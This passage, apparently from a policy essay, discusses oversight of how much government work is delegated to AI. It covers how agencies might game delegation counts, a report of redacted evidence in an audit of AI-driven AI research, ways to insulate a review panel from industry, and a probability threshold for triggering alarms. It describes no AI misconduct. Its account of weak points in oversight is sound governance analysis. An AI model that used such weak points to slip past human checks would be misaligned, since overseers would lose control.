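Once a number has consequences, organisations will try to improve it. If the law counted decisions that a person had approved, an agency could have one official approve thousands a day. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who receive too many requests for review may start approving them by habit, and that organisations might keep a person in the process mainly to take the blame. An agency could also group 1,000 kinds of decision into ten and report delegating only ten.

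Unannounced tests are harder to game than counts, since staff must find the flaw or run the office. Inspectors also need access to the evidence. Pistillo and colleagues report that in the most extensive independent assessment so far of AI's role in AI research, most of the decisive evidence was redacted, and a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. They conclude that voluntary arrangements probably won't be enough in the long run.

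Companies may also try to influence the body that sets the rules. The forum post *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup* argues that people with an economic interest in AI are already turning it into political influence. Country A could pay its panel from a fixed levy, stagger the members' terms and bar them from working for AI companies soon afterwards. These protections would help little if parliament could abolish the panel after one unwelcome finding, so changing the trigger might require votes in two successive parliaments.

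### The cost of a premature alarm

Critics could object that a premature alarm does harm too. People may wait longer for benefits or medical treatment while agencies pause the adoption of better systems, and the country may lose business to its rivals. How much evidence it needs therefore depends on what the alarm makes it do. If acting saves B units when the danger is real and costs C units when it isn't, the country should act if the probability of danger is above

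C / (B + C)

Suppose for simplicity that B is 1,000 units for any response. A six-month pause in new transfers that costs 20 units is justified once the probability passes about 2%. Returning all delegated work to people costs 500 units, so it is justified only if the probability is above 33%.

Repeated false alarms would raise these thresholds, because ministries that had been through several pointless pauses would be slower to comply with the next. If that halved the benefit of acting, the pause would need a probability of nearly 4% to be justified. That is still low, but the country would find it harder to get anyone to take the pause seriously. It could limit the damage by calling the early stages "tests" and reserving "catastrophe" for a loss it had good evidence people could not reverse.
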